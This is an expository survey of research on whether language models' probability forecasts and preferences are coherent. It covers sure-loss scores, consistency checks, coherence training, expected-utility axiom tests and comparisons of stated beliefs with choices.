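In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' forecasts satisfied ten relations. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, and the probability of *P* times the probability of *Q* given *P* must equal the probability of both. The questions, drawn from prediction websites and news articles, concerned events between May and August 2024 that the models had not seen in training. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

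Their measure of incoherence is also a guaranteed profit, but the opponent trades with a market maker whose prices move by a logarithmic rule, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation score about 0.01, their threshold for failing a check, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057. Andrews's score is 0.05 for both pairs, although the second mistake seems larger, because it treats the negation as nearly impossible when the claim's probability leaves it an 11% chance.

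Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from prediction websites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed about as often when asked the same question in different words. The models tested are now several generations old.

Across models, more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Models that violated the conditional-probability rule more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on the news questions. Other checks were much less informative. For negation the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke this rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at both consistency and accuracy. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also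 correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

Andrews and Sarkar applied the sure-loss score itself to fifteen models. They showed each model a stock's daily returns over the past 60 days, without the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, which makes 14 events without the impossible and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users were asking. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. If each ticket pays $1 when its event happens, someone who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes about 1.1 cents for certain.

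The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would typically require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking them by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by sure loss (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could affect their accuracy scores.

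The sure loss was larger on questions that linked two stocks or several days. Changes to the prompt that should have made no difference also raised it, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to count the past returns in each range and adjust from there made its answers less coherent, but giving it the counts made them more coherent.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The most and least coherent models differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions, was unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and tended to accompany wrong answers. This suggests that inconsistent answers from a model can warn a user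 about an individual question, which a correlation across models cannot establish.

All of these tests concern events in the world. Nobody seems to have published a sure-loss test of a language model on mathematical claims. A tester could ask a model to price $1 bets on each of the ten possible values of a remote digit, assuming only that exactly one value is correct. They could then give the model a proof of the answer and check whether its price for the correct value rose to $1. They could also measure the model's accuracy, since anyone with a computer can look up the digits.

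### Training for coherence

Coherent models forecast better, but Paleka and colleagues found that making GPT-4o mini more consistent did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Their system asked the model several related questions, computed the consistent forecasts that an arbitrageur would bet on, and reported one of those as its answer. This improved consistency on the relations the system corrected, but not reliably on others.

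This is consistent with a theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from earlier work, because the theorem is about the total error across a list of prices. Moving an incoherent list to the nearest coherent one, with distance measured by squared differences, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. For prices of 0.60 on *A* and 0.50 on not-*A*, moving to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.405 if *A* is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it's false. But if *A* is true, the squared error on *A* alone rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. Someone who cares about one question can therefore end up with a worse answer, and even the guaranteed reduction in total error is small.

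Models can also be trained on outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles published up to April 2025 and used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model gave a short answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. It received 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was right and −*q*² if it was wrong, so it maximized its expected reward by stating the true probability. The researchers added a reward for accuracy to this score, because training on accuracy alone made the probabilities worse and training on the probability score alone discouraged the model from attempting hard questions.

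They tested the model on events from May to August 2025. It matched much larger commercial models, and its answers became more consistent on the checks that Paleka and colleagues designed. Andrews points out that the training didn't reward consistency directly. The same rule could train a model on mathematical claims with known answers. If a model couldn't tell whether a digit was 1, its best policy would be to say 10%, whereas the sure-loss score would push it to 0%.

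Dragonevskiy argues that predicting text itself causes incoherence. Suppose half the writers in a training set assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in somewhat different styles. A perfect predictor of that text might affirm the claim with 60% probability when asked in the first group's style and 40% when asked in the second's. Someone could then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it for 60. More data wouldn't help, because style does predict what these writers say. Dragonevskiy grants that the predictor predicts the text correctly, but the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

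He then trained models against a trader that searched for profitable bets. Before training, bets across phrasings or on negations earned a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern that he had not trained on. But half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. When he added a term that rewarded calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies), the results met all the criteria he had registered in advance. However, the 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent but also nearly maximally confident on most questions. These are one author's experiments on small models, and he reports that the training did not reduce false statements of fact.

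### Tests of preferences

Andrews describes an early test of preferences, based on Afriat's theorem, in which Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four settings: risk, time, other people's welfare and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting, better than people had done in comparable experiments. However, the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself than a richer test would. Andrews also mentions a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a professional role, such as biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

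Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families obey the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. To test transitivity, for instance, they asked for moral judgments on each pair from a set of three options. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of the $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and stay with it. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the axioms more often than those that didn't.

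The prompts for two axioms, continuity and independence, told the model to maximise its monetary gain. The scores on these axioms therefore partly measure whether a model can calculate an average, and are weaker evidence of whether it has preferences of its own.

Tak and colleagues also report near-complete ambiguity aversion, a strong preference for known chances over unknown ones. The models could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture, and nearly all chose the known urn. This would contradict expected utility if a model also preferred the known urn when betting on black, because it would then have to think that red and black each had less than an even chance in the unknown urn. As Tak and colleagues describe the test, only one colour ever paid, so the choice is also consistent with a belief that the unknown urn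 contains fewer red balls.

Researchers disagree more about larger models. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between paired descriptions of outcomes, fitted utility functions to the choices, and reported that larger and more capable models had more coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and ask whether the preferences extend to new cases.

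They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step "ladder". They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As the outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often. If a model prefers *A* to *B* and an improved *A* to *A*, but chooses *B* over the improved *A*, its preferences form a cycle.

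When Ajayi and colleagues had models choose between two steps of a ladder, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. When the models compared the steps with the other outcomes instead, only 59.5% of the sequences never went down. The table gives the second percentage for the models they tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
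| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, which is evidence against the claim that coherence increases with scale. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

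Their measure counts one small dip in seven steps as a failure, even though most failing sequences rose overall, but it passes a flat sequence. Claude Opus 4.6's sequences were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable trend. A flat sequence is reasonable if the other outcome is so good or so bad that no improvement matters, but it would also appear if the model ignored the improvement. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which might have given it an advantage, though a different model and human reviewers checked them.

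The results seem to show that a good fit on fixed choices does not establish a coherent set of values. They are still consistent with a weaker version of the claim by Mazeika and colleagues, since a model's choices on some steps of a ladder helped to predict its choices on others.

### Stated beliefs and actual choices

A model's stated probabilities and its choices might each be coherent but have nothing to do with each other. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical cases. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session they gave it the same details and asked it to choose an action.

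One of their tests compares patients to whom the model assigned the same probability of disease, say 30%. If the patients it chose to treat are ill more often than those it chose not to treat, its choices contain information about the disease that the stated probability left out. An agent that believed the stated probability and chose by it, even approximately, would not produce this pattern. Another test checks whether the choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires the experimenter to know how the model values the outcomes.

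Yamin and colleagues tested several families of models in four medical settings. The stated probabilities left out information that could be inferred from the models' choices, but the difference was small for the strongest models. They point out that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since a model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the first test. In a follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues use the stated probabilities and the choices together to estimate which losses a model acts as if it were minimising.

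This bears on Meacham and Weisberg's objection that a representation theorem can't tell us an agent's actual beliefs. Yamin and colleagues ask the model for its probabilities instead of deriving them from its choices, then check whether those probabilities could explain the choices. The claim that the model acts on these beliefs can therefore turn out to be false.

For logical uncertainty, the test would need a further control. Suppose a model is asked for the probability that 91 is prime and answers 30% without calculating. Asked in another session to bet on it, the model might try dividing by 7 and bet correctly. It would then fail the test because its bet used information that its stated probability lacked, even though both answers accurately reflected what it knew at the time. The experimenter would have to keep the amount of reasoning about the same in both sessions.

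### Coherent and wrong

The simplest objection to training for coherence is that coherent beliefs can be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who has a sure-loss score of zero despite being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A model that was certain the 10,000th digit was 3 and gave every other value zero probability would also seem perfectly coherent to a tester who didn't know the digit. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check.

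Andrews accepts this, writing that a model which satisfies all the axioms has a probability function and a utility function, but that both could be terrible. He offers the scores as an addition to other forms of training and testing, such as human feedback and comparison with actual outcomes. He also sees an advantage in their not favouring any particular values, since a developer can penalise contradictions without choosing the model's values. Dragonevskiy's collapsed training runs suggest that the other signals have to be present during the same training, because a model can otherwise avoid the penalty by becoming uninformative.

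A deeper objection is that rational-choice theory may not be a suitable foundation for the behaviour of language models at all, for which Andrews cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025). One reason for doubt is that a language model can play many characters, and it is unclear why a pessimistic doctor and an optimistic salesman should assign the same probability to a claim. Andrews avoids comparing the two by fixing a role, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same role. If changing the format of a question changes the model's answer, a tester can call that incoherence or a change of character.

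Andrews concedes that the choice of axioms matters and that full expected utility may be too narrow. He suggests weaker theories, for which economists have recently developed tests on finite data. In one of these theories, the agent has a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them, so a preference for the urn with known chances no longer counts as an error. This partly answers the objection, since a tester can choose a standard that permits caution, but the tester must still assume that some standard of this family is appropriate.

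But the weaker theories don't help with uncertainty about a digit, because they still use Savage's consistent states. A model that would pay 5 cents for a $1 ticket on Lipman's digit being 1 would also fail these tests if the tester had worked out the digit.
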